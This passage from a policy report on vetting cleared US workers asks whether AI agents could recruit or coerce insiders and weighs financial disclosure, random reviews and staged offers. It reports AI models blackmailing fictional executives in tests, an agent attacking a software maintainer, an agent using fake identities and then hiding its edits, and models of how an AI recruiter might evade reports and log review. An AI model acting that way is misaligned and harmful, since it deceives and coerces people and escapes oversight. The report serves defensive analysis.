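The last case matters most for technicians who maintain critical systems. Other rules partly fill the gap. Federal ethics rules require government employees to disclose corruption, and a contractor that learns of possible sabotage must report it to the FBI. The contractor rule also covers efforts by "any individual, regardless of nationality" to elicit information from a cleared employee, whether or not the information is classified.

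Older guidance for contractors, reproduced by FAS, also required reports of efforts "to compromise a cleared employee". That phrase would cover a bribe for sabotage, but the current rule omits it. A pamphlet from DCSA (2021) still lists such efforts as an example of a reportable contact, along with contact from anyone who asks about coworkers or job duties. Contractor staff who follow their training may therefore report more than the rule requires.

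Training can also narrow what people watch for. The ODNI briefing repeats the duty to report blackmail and enticement, but its examples of targeting involve foreign services and travel abroad. A worker who remembers only those examples might report a stranger met at a conference overseas but ignore a friendly recruiter who claims to live in the United States.

### When the recruiter is an AI

SEAD 3 does not mention AI, but it requires workers to report attempts to obtain secrets, regardless of who or what makes them. A worker must therefore report a request from an AI for a classified file. A worker who mistakes an AI for a person should follow the same rules as for any other online contact. The report should include the method of contact and the electronic address, which may be more useful to investigators than a false name.

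SEAD 3 is weaker on what happens before the request. It defines a foreign national as a "person" who is not a US citizen or national. A worker who exchanges personal details with a foreign friend online must therefore report it, but one who confides the same details to what they know is a chatbot need not, unless they suspect that a foreign intelligence service is behind it. Those details could include debts, grievances or an affair, all of which would help a recruiter.

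Agencies can add reporting duties without waiting for ODNI to rewrite SEAD 3. They could require workers to report any contact, human or not, that offers money or applies pressure in connection with their access, or asks which systems they can reach. This would be more practical than requiring them to report every conversation with a chatbot, which would overwhelm security staff with useless reports because so many people use AI every day.

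## What changes if the recruiter is a capable AI that knows the warning signs?

Knowing the warning signs would give an AI little advantage over foreign intelligence services, which have always been able to read the same public rules. The bigger change would be the number of workers it could approach and the time it could spend on each. No public case shows an AI recruiting a cleared worker on its own initiative. In experiments, however, AI systems have been more persuasive than trained people and have blackmailed fictional executives. In July 2026, an AI agent used fake identities to pressure a real software developer.

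### Rules that anyone can read

The US government publishes its adjudicative guidelines, its reporting thresholds and the categories of data in the automated checks. Workers need this information to follow the rules and to know why they could lose a clearance, but foreign services can read it too. Ana Montes even photographed her own security file for Cuba.

A spy who knows the warning signs may still show them. Aldrich Ames expected questions about his house but paid for it in cash. An AI could advise a worker every day, whereas a human handler may have to arrange secret meetings. But the worker could still ignore the advice.

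### How people respond to a known rule

The theory of strategic classification deals with people who know how a decision rule works and change their behaviour to get a better result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant can then change the details that Jury will see, but does so only if the benefit of acceptance outweighs the burden of making the change. Jury wants to judge Contestant's original details correctly, so it should choose a rule that accounts for these changes.

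One example is a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, because children from homes with more books tend to do better. If parents learn of the rule, they can fill an attic with unread books, and the number no longer predicts much about how the child will do. A rule works better if it relies on something that is hard to change. A spammer, for instance, can't remove a link to malicious software without defeating the purpose of the message.

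Checking can also make a signal harder to fake. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 units or exaggerate their assets at a cost of 0.2. An applicant caught lying ends up 2 units worse off than one who is accepted. If the lender catches 5% of lies, the expected cost of lying is 0.2 plus 5% of 2, or 0.3, so lying costs less than earning the credential. If the lender catches 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0 and the applicant earns the credential instead.

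In vetting, a published, fixed threshold generally loses value faster than a signal that varies or that the worker can't observe, because workers can tell whether they have crossed a known threshold but not what a colleague has noticed. Some of the most durable signals are acts that the crime itself requires, such as copying a file. Published thresholds remain useful for ordinary debts and arrests, since most of the people involved aren't trying to deceive anyone.

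Keeping the rules secret is not a complete answer. Hardt and colleagues note that rules can leak and that outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, found conditions in which hiding a rule makes decisions less accurate, partly because the decision-maker has to predict how people will respond to a rule they can only guess at. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) found that secrecy can increase the worst-case number of mistakes when decisions are repeated.

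Adding randomness to the vetting rules may work better than keeping them secret. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, showed that the best rule with a random element is always at least as accurate as the best fixed rule, and sometimes more accurate. But *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) found that, in many cases, a decision-maker who announces such a rule will be tempted to depart from it. A legal requirement can help prevent that, and Congress already requires agencies to check cleared workers at random or irregular times.

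Checks can lead to false accusations against honest people, so more checking isn't always better. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, the best level of checking is just enough to deter cheating. They also found that an institution that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm prefers lighter penalties and more checks.

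### Can an AI persuade a stranger?

Early studies of AI persuasion gave mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) concluded that AI could match human persuaders, but that its success depended heavily on how people used it.

Newer systems did better in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

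In another experiment, participants talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser, then chose how much of a real £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can put into a conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. An AI posing as a person would probably have to keep to similar limits, but would still be as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

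The effects also faded. The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after about ten months. In the donation experiment, no effect on a new decision was detectable after four and a half months. A recruiter who needs years of secrets would therefore have to keep persuading the worker, though a single act of sabotage might need only one successful conversation.

Personal information may make an AI more convincing. A 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues had 900 participants debate either a person or GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. When GPT-4 had information about its opponent, its odds of persuading that person were 81.2% higher than those of a human without such information, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). The vetting files found stolen in 2015 would give a recruiter far more personal information than GPT-4 had in the study.

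None of these experiments asked anyone to commit a crime. Participants risked almost nothing by changing their minds about a policy or giving away a few pence, but a cleared worker can go to prison for selling secrets.

### A week of deception

Recruiting a spy usually takes longer than 14 minutes. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI could win someone's trust over a week. They told 22 people that each would chat with two partners on WhatsApp for a study of online relationships. One partner was a trained member of university staff and the other was an AI pretending to be human. Both followed a plan based on romance scammers' methods.

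On the last day, each partner asked their participants to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of its participants and the human partners persuaded 18%, or roughly ten people and four. Participants also reported more trust in the AI. One participant began to suspect it because its answers were so caring, but believed its denial and later called it a "new friend".

The study was small. Its rules required participants to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so it doesn't show whether a busy worker would keep answering a stranger. The human partners had only six hours of training. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than betraying an employer. However, the AI ran on models that are now well behind the best available.

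Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia and found that scammers already used AI widely for tasks such as writing messages and translation, though people still ran the operations. People also ran the Chinese and North Korean hacking operations that used AI to impersonate recruiters, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*.

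### Hiring people and handling money

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, can already hire people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) studied RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could pay people for physical tasks. An agent can post a job through software, and the site holds the payment in escrow. Within two weeks of opening, the site reported 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries.

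That figure counts sign-ups, not completed jobs, and it doesn't show how many of those people had security clearances. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes RentAHuman's operation and funding as opaque, and argues that AI agents could also hire people through ordinary freelance sites. An agent could therefore pay someone to take a photograph or deliver a parcel without that person knowing why. Recruiting a cleared worker is harder, because the worker would usually recognise a request for secrets as a crime.

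AI agents can also run small businesses. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions Project Vend, in which an AI agent runs a profitable shop in an office. People set up that shop and know what the agent is doing. Building up a secret fund is much harder for an agent, and there appears to be no public case of one doing so to pay a bribe.

### Blackmail in tests

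In 2025 Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported tests of 16 AI models from several companies. Each model managed email at a fictional company and was instructed to promote American interests. It learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that day with a system that had different goals. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times per model and counted how often each model used the affair to threaten the executive.

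| Model | Different goals and a replacement threat | Replacement threat only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone when both the threat and the conflict over goals were absent. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

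The researchers had adjusted the artificial scenario to make bad behaviour more likely and had closed off honest ways for the model to achieve its goal. They also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was in a test. The results show that the models could recognise and use a personal secret, but they do not show how often the models would do so in ordinary work.

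These rates are also out of date. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on similar scenarios brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero. That model still misbehaved more than later ones in situations unlike its training, so a good score on the blackmail test alone would be weak evidence of safety. Teaching models the reasons for good behaviour worked better across different situations.

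Lynch and colleagues found other failures in simulations of newer models, including cases where an AI coached people to disclose confidential information. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file and helped a user blackmail a fellow board member.

### Pressure on real people

Two incidents involved real people, though neither concerned a cleared worker. In one, a volunteer who maintained the charting software matplotlib rejected code from an AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to force them to reverse the decision, according to Lynch and colleagues.

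The other took place in July 2026 during hacking tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

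No one had told the agent to deceive people, but AISI had given it internet access and switched off some safeguards. In some runs, faulty instructions had also led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task as intended. AISI is not sure whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people.

The maintainer was in a similar position to a technician who controls updates to a critical network, because the agent needed approval from one person with the right access. But the agent offered no bribe, and approving code is a normal part of a maintainer's job, unlike handing over a classified file, which is plainly illegal.

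In the closest recent case involving a clearance, humans ran the scheme. According to *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026), a 62-year-old contractor let others use his identity and top secret clearance to apply for almost 100 jobs in 2025, with limited success.

The lack of a known AI recruitment is only modest reassurance, because a worker might not realise that an online contact was an AI.

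### What happens when an AI approaches fifty people?

An AI can hold many conversations at once for little money, whereas a human handler has limited time. But each worker it approaches might report it. If each of fifty workers has an independent 5% chance of reporting, the chance that none does is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one report is about 92%. The table shows how the chance of at least one report changes with the number of workers and the reporting rate.

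| Workers approached | 1% reporting rate | 5% reporting rate | 20% reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 19% | 59% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | Over 99% |
| 200 | 87% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Nobody knows the true rate. The first row matters most where only a few people control access to a system. The recruiter has few people to approach there, so an AI's low costs help it less, but security staff are also less likely to receive a warning.

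The AI needs a worker to agree before a report stops it. Suppose each worker has a 2% chance of agreeing, an illustrative figure, and a 5% chance of reporting. If the AI approached fifty workers one at a time and the first report ended the campaign, it would have about a 28% chance of recruiting someone first. If it approached them all at once, its chance would depend on how quickly security staff acted.

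Workers who receive the same cover story may all believe it or all doubt it, so their decisions to report may not be independent. If fifty workers each had an independent 5% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be 92%. Suppose instead that the story is equally likely to be weak enough that each worker has a 10% chance of reporting it, or so convincing that nobody does. The average reporting rate is still 5%, but the chance of at least one report falls to about 50%. One report can also lead to others, because if it prompts a warning, later workers are more likely to recognise the approach.

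A report about one odd message may not reveal a campaign, because workers at different agencies and contractors report to different security offices, and each office may see only a stranger asking an unusual question. If only one report in five leads anyone to discover the campaign, the chance that each approach exposes it falls from 5% to 1%. The chance of discovery after fifty approaches is 39%.

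Some recruiters also have more to lose from exposure than others. An intelligence service could lose an officer or a long-running source, while an AI working for that service might lose only a false identity. But if an AI were acting against its developer's wishes, one traced conversation could lead the developer to shut it down.

### The sceptical case and the reply

Sceptics can argue that money is a serious obstacle for an AI acting alone. It has no salary, and banks and exchanges require customers to prove their identity. It would have to earn money, steal it or divert funds entrusted to it, and the owner or a payment company might notice. Even a cryptocurrency payment could leave a trail.

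Trust may be even harder to obtain. Gregg Bergersen, the Pentagon weapons analyst, believed a friend who travelled with him and gave him cash, and Jonathan Toebbe wanted proof that he was dealing with a real government. An AI can't meet a worker for dinner or offer the protection of a state. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that persuasive ability is useless if the AI can't reach its target, and that identity checks on messaging services may become stricter.

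An AI that runs on a company's servers may also leave a record of everything it writes. A human handler's promises may survive only in the worker's memory, but the company's logs could contain all fifty of the AI's approaches. AISI had records of its tests, so it could review all 122 runs after it discovered the problem.

An AI recruiter may not need much money. Most of the recent spies in Herbig's data received none, and threats or appeals to belief may cost almost nothing. An AI working for a government or a criminal group could also use its employer's money, which makes that arrangement more plausible in the near future than an AI with its own secret fund.

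Not every worker demands proof or an in-person meeting, either. Jinchao Wei, one of the sailors who spied for China, worked for a man he had met on social media. The AI in the week-long study communicated only by text and still won more trust than its human rivals.

Logs help only if someone knows to read them. Gressel and colleagues gave three companies' content filters 250 simulated conversations from the early, friendly stages of a romance scam, and the filters flagged none. A recruiter's first weeks of conversation might look just as harmless. If the model runs on the recruiter's own computers, no outside company has the logs. Even AISI, which was running the tests, noticed the behaviour only on July 28, three days after it began, when its security monitoring detected unusual network traffic.

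## What would make corrupt payments easier to catch?

Yearly financial reviews of a few thousand people in the most critical posts would probably do more against bribery than wider automated checks on everyone. Reviewers could read bank statements, which routine checks do not cover, and would focus on the posts where one corrupt worker can do the most harm. But the reviews would expose few people, and financial records would not reveal a worker who expects no money. Staged approaches, shared reports and safe ways to ask for help could cover some of those cases.

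### Financial disclosure

President Clinton's 1995 order, signed the year after Aldrich Ames's arrest, requires financial disclosure from people with regular access to the most sensitive secrets. They now file Standard Form 714, which the U.S. Army says was designed to detect unexplained affluence. A technician who maintains a critical network but sees none of these secrets may not have to file.

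Officials can compare the household finances reported on the form with other records. A worker who has taken a bribe must either leave the money out, which is a false statement, or invent a source for it, which investigators can check.

Agencies were slow to adopt it. The Defense Department's deadline for full use was the end of 2012, 17 years after the order. *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), by the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, reported that the FBI was not complying and required only certain senior staff to file. The review followed the arrest of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow.

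A financial disclosure form might have helped investigators in Hanssen's 1996 reinvestigation. Two people told them that his children had college scholarships, another that his wife's wealthy family helped them, and a fourth that he had money troubles. Nobody checked which account was right. Hanssen later told the commission that only "a complete investigation of my financial positions and deposits to bank accounts" could have exposed him.

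The FBI began a disclosure programme in August 2003. About 10,000 employees had to file in 2006, and the bureau hoped to cover all 19,000 with access to intelligence sources and methods by 2008, according to the Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007). The inspector general praised the pace but did not say how many spies or debtors the forms had exposed, so the review is evidence of how many employees the programme covered, but not of how well it detected wrongdoing or debt.

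A disclosure form alone is weak because a spy can lie on it. Ames had a false gift letter ready to explain his house. The form can also miss spending on people outside the household. In 1991 Hanssen bought a Mercedes for a woman and registered it in her name at his own home address. TIME reported that a commercial database of vehicle registrations would have revealed the car. Disclosure therefore works best if someone checks the answers. At the CIA in 2002, software screened employees' yearly filings, analysts examined the unusual ones, and a specialist branch handled cases that an interview could not resolve.

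### Random deep reviews

In a random deep review, officials would read several months of a randomly chosen cleared worker's bank statements and interview the worker about any unexplained money. By law, consent to see bank records lasts three months at most, which makes continuous monitoring impractical but leaves enough time for a single review.

Reviews deter people only if they think they might face one. If officials picked 1% of workers for review each year, a given worker would have about a 5% chance of being reviewed within five years. At 10% a year, the chance would be 41%. Reviewing 10% of everyone in continuous vetting would mean 380,000 reviews a year, so frequent reviews are realistic only for a small group.

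The best evidence that random checks find hidden problems comes from a 2012 Army pilot. Luckey, Stebbins and colleagues describe it in *Assessing Continuous Evaluation Approaches for Insider Threats* (2019), a study for the research organisation RAND. Researchers ran automated record and social media checks on 4,000 randomly chosen cleared personnel. The Army revoked 35 clearances and gave 18 people conditional access. The checks also found 24 people with more than $25,000 in unpaid debts that nobody had reported, but the published results do not mention any spies.

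A second pilot that year compared automated checks with traditional top secret investigations of contractor staff. The automated checks found 35 cases that the investigators missed, and the investigators found 23 that the automated checks missed, which supports using both.

Luckey and colleagues object to random sampling because it wastes time on employees who do not warrant scrutiny. They would rather examine people whose records raise an alert. That makes sense for debts and arrests, but a worker who quietly saves a bribe may never trigger an alert.

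The other objection is cost. RAND estimated that automated checks cost $0.20 to $5 per person a month, and a top secret investigation about $5,596. It estimated that replacing reinvestigations with automated checks could save about $28 billion over 25 years, or $1.1 billion a year, before the cost of following up alerts. All of the net saving came from top secret clearances, because at $5 a month the automated checks cost more than the cheap, infrequent reinvestigations of people with secret clearances. Even if a deep review cost as much as a top secret investigation, 10,000 a year would cost $56 million, about 5% of the estimated annual saving.

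### All alerts or 10,000 people?

The earlier worked example had 180,000 alerts a year, and reviewing each for an hour would take 180,000 hours. The same time would allow 18 hours a year for each of 10,000 people in critical posts. The comparison below rests on four assumptions, and only the first two come from the earlier example:

- Forty of 4 million workers are corrupted.
- The automated checks flag 30% of them and reviewers recognise half of those, so reviewing alerts exposes 15%.
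- Two of the 40 hold critical posts. This is a guess, and it makes corruption 20 times as common there as in the whole workforce, because recruiters look for valuable access.
- A deep check exposes half of the corrupted people it covers. This is also a guess.

| Use of 180,000 hours | Exposed in critical posts | Exposed elsewhere | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every alert | 0.3 | 5.7 | 6 |
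| Check 10,000 people in critical posts | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Reviewing alerts exposes six times as many people as the deep checks do. The deep checks prevent more harm only if a corrupted worker in a critical post does more than about eight times as much damage as one elsewhere. A difference that large seems plausible for someone who can disable a national network, but not for everyone on a list of 10,000.

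The result depends heavily on the guesses. If the automated checks flag only 9% of corrupted workers, as the evidence on bank reports suggests, the deep checks become the better option once the damage is about twice as great. But if corruption is no more common in critical posts than elsewhere, the deep checks would expose one person every 20 years, and the damage would have to be about 170 times as great for them to be the better option.

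The government would still have to read alerts, because many concern arrests and other urgent problems. The realistic choice is whether to hire about 100 more reviewers for the deep checks. On these assumptions, the added reviewers would expose roughly one more corrupted worker a year, in a post where corruption matters most.

### Staged offers

Some police forces test their officers with staged opportunities for corruption. CSVR (2003), a South African research centre, distinguishes targeted tests of officers already under suspicion from random tests. Both are meant to make officers think any member of the public could be a tester.

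Reports of corruption inside Moldova's police rose by 58% after testing began, according to DCAF (2021), a Geneva-based centre that works on police and military reform. New York officers also reported more attempted bribes. These results are promising because early reports are so useful in spy cases. But they only compare reporting before and after testing began, and some of the New York reports may have been about the staged offers used in the tests.

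U4, an anti-corruption research centre, concludes that targeted tests work better than random ones because they find more for the money and testers can tailor them to the person. Failures can be rare even among officers who give cause for concern. City Journal reported that four officers failed in about 90 New York tests over a year, although those tests provoked officers to see if they would lose their tempers and did not offer bribes.

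An agency could randomly test cleared workers using the harmless approaches suggested earlier for measuring how often people report. For example, someone posing as a consultant might offer generous pay and ask which systems the worker can reach. If an agency ran 1,000 such tests and 5% of workers reported them, it would know the true rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. That would be enough to tell which column of the earlier table on an AI's fifty approaches is closest to reality. The agency could use AI to run the conversations cheaply, as a recruiter might.

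The main objection to testing workers with staged bribes is that a large offer to someone in debt might corrupt a worker who would otherwise have stayed honest, and a court might treat it as entrapment. Agencies could reserve offers of money for people they already have good reason to suspect. If a worker fails to report an approach in a random test, the agency could respond with training instead of punishment.

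A programme at IARPA, which funds US intelligence research, tried something similar in 2015, when it sought ways to provoke revealing responses from possible insiders (FAS, 2015). Two years later, the programme's managers told RAND that existing detection systems were producing too many false alarms.

### Joining signals across people

A payment that looks innocent in one worker's account may look suspicious if the same obscure payer also pays two of the worker's colleagues. Software could search for payers, devices or email addresses that several people in critical posts share.

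Chance alone would produce few matches. If 10 million small businesses each paid 50 people picked at random from about 260 million American adults, only about 18 of those businesses would pay two or more of 10,000 critical workers. The real number would be far higher, because colleagues live near one another and share landlords, tutors and sports clubs. Analysts would have to rule out these innocent matches first.

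Searching ordinary payments would severely invade privacy. Officials would need to see whom thousands of workers and their families deal with, including doctors, churches and political groups, and the people on the other side of each payment would not have consented. The method would also miss cash. Tai Shen Kuo paid two Defense Department employees, James Fondren and Gregg Bergersen, in cash while both had access to secrets.

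A less intrusive version would compare only records the government already holds, such as suspicious activity reports, disclosure forms and workers' reports of strange contacts. It could reveal that one supposed recruiter had written to people at five agencies, even if no one had accepted any money.

Agencies have struggled to connect warning signs about even one person. In 2007, DOJ OIG found that the FBI still had no fully working central store of damaging information about its own staff. Its review included Leandro Aragoncillo, an FBI analyst who passed documents to current and former Philippine officials. Before the FBI hired him, a credit report showed heavy debts and a recent large repayment, but the reviewer saw nothing relevant in it. Later, a colleague noticed him searching case files for "Philippines" and "corruption" and told the security officer, who doubted there was cause for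 concern.

The Performance Accountability Council is merging vetting records into one repository, mainly to speed up vetting. That could make such comparisons easier. But it is unclear what stage 2.0 of continuous vetting will add, and the council's published milestones don't include bank records, random deep reviews or staged offers.

### Reducing the motive and the fear

Hanssen said he began spying in 1979 because his pay could not support a growing family in New York. He told the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs that he would have asked the FBI's employee assistance service for financial counselling if he had been sure it was confidential. A convicted spy has reason to present himself this way, so his account is weak evidence that counselling would have stopped him. But it suggests that help should come from someone who does not decide on clearances.

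Debt counselling is cheap enough to try without strong proof that it works. If the Army pilot's rate of large unreported debts held for all 3.8 million people in continuous vetting, about 23,000 people would have such debts. Counselling them at an assumed $1,000 each would cost $23 million, and would benefit many people whom no recruiter ever approaches.

Hanssen's case also shows the value and the limits of offering leniency to workers who report themselves early. In 1981 he broke off contact with the Soviets and told his wife, his priest and his lawyer what he had done, but the government learned of this first period of spying only after his arrest 20 years later. By 1981 he had already betrayed a Soviet officer who was secretly working for the United States, so a promise of full forgiveness would have been hard to defend. A rule could instead promise the most leniency to workers who report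 before they hand anything over, and a reduced penalty to those who come forward later.

Relatives also need a way to report concerns. Luckey and colleagues found no central channel through which family members, neighbours or co-workers could do so anonymously, and recommended creating one. Some anonymous tips would be malicious, so officials would need other evidence before acting.

An agency could temporarily move a threatened worker to other duties on full pay, so that the blackmailer would gain nothing by continuing to demand access. But a sudden transfer might reveal that the worker had asked for help, and the US government can do little to protect a worker's parent who lives under a hostile government. There appears to be no public trial of leniency for workers who report, or of protection for them, as a defence against spying.

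### Privacy, error, morale and recruitment

Reading a family's bank statements is intrusive, but the reviews would apply to few people, who would know the terms before they accepted the post. Officials could also delete the statements once they had finished. RAND argues that continuous evaluation may invade privacy less than the old system did, because it uses the same kinds of records and only people with alerts face closer scrutiny. That argument does not cover a family's bank statements.

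False suspicions would outnumber real cases. If deep checks wrongly cast serious suspicion on 2% of the people reviewed, they would affect 200 innocent workers a year for each corrupt one exposed. The CIA had this problem after the Ames case, when it referred several hundred employees with unresolved polygraph results for further investigation. Some cases stayed open for years and held up promotions, and colleagues called the people concerned "ghosts". Investigators eventually closed all but a few as unrelated to spying, but the commission described the effect on morale as devastating. Firm deadlines would help, as would a rule that workers keep their jobs and prospects unless a second kind of evidence supports the suspicion.

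Tougher checks might also drive away people with rare skills. The Performance Accountability Council already acknowledges that many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of vetting. Hiring is also slow. According to Czyz, even the fastest 90% of initial top secret clearances took an average of 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114. If 5% of the 10,000 critical workers resigned over the reviews each year, agencies would have 500 sensitive posts to refill annually. Extra pay for those posts could offset some of this, and separate reviewers would keep the checks from slowing hiring.

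### Which measures work without a payment?

Measures that depend on finding payments do little against a worker like Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba out of conviction and lived on her salary. Measures that reveal the recruiter, or give the worker a reason to speak up, apply more widely.

| Measure | Unpaid worker acting from belief | Worker under threat |
|---|---|---|
| Financial disclosure | No | Only if the pressure comes from debt or the blackmailer also takes money |
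| Random deep review | Sometimes, through the interview | Sometimes, if the worker trusts the interviewer |
| Staged offers | Little, unless the test appeals to belief | Yes, if practice makes workers quicker to report |
| Joining signals across people | Yes, if others report the same recruiter | Yes, if others report the same blackmailer |
| Debt help | No | Yes, if debt is the source of the pressure |
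| Lenient early reporting and protection | Only if the worker has second thoughts | Yes, probably more than any other measure |
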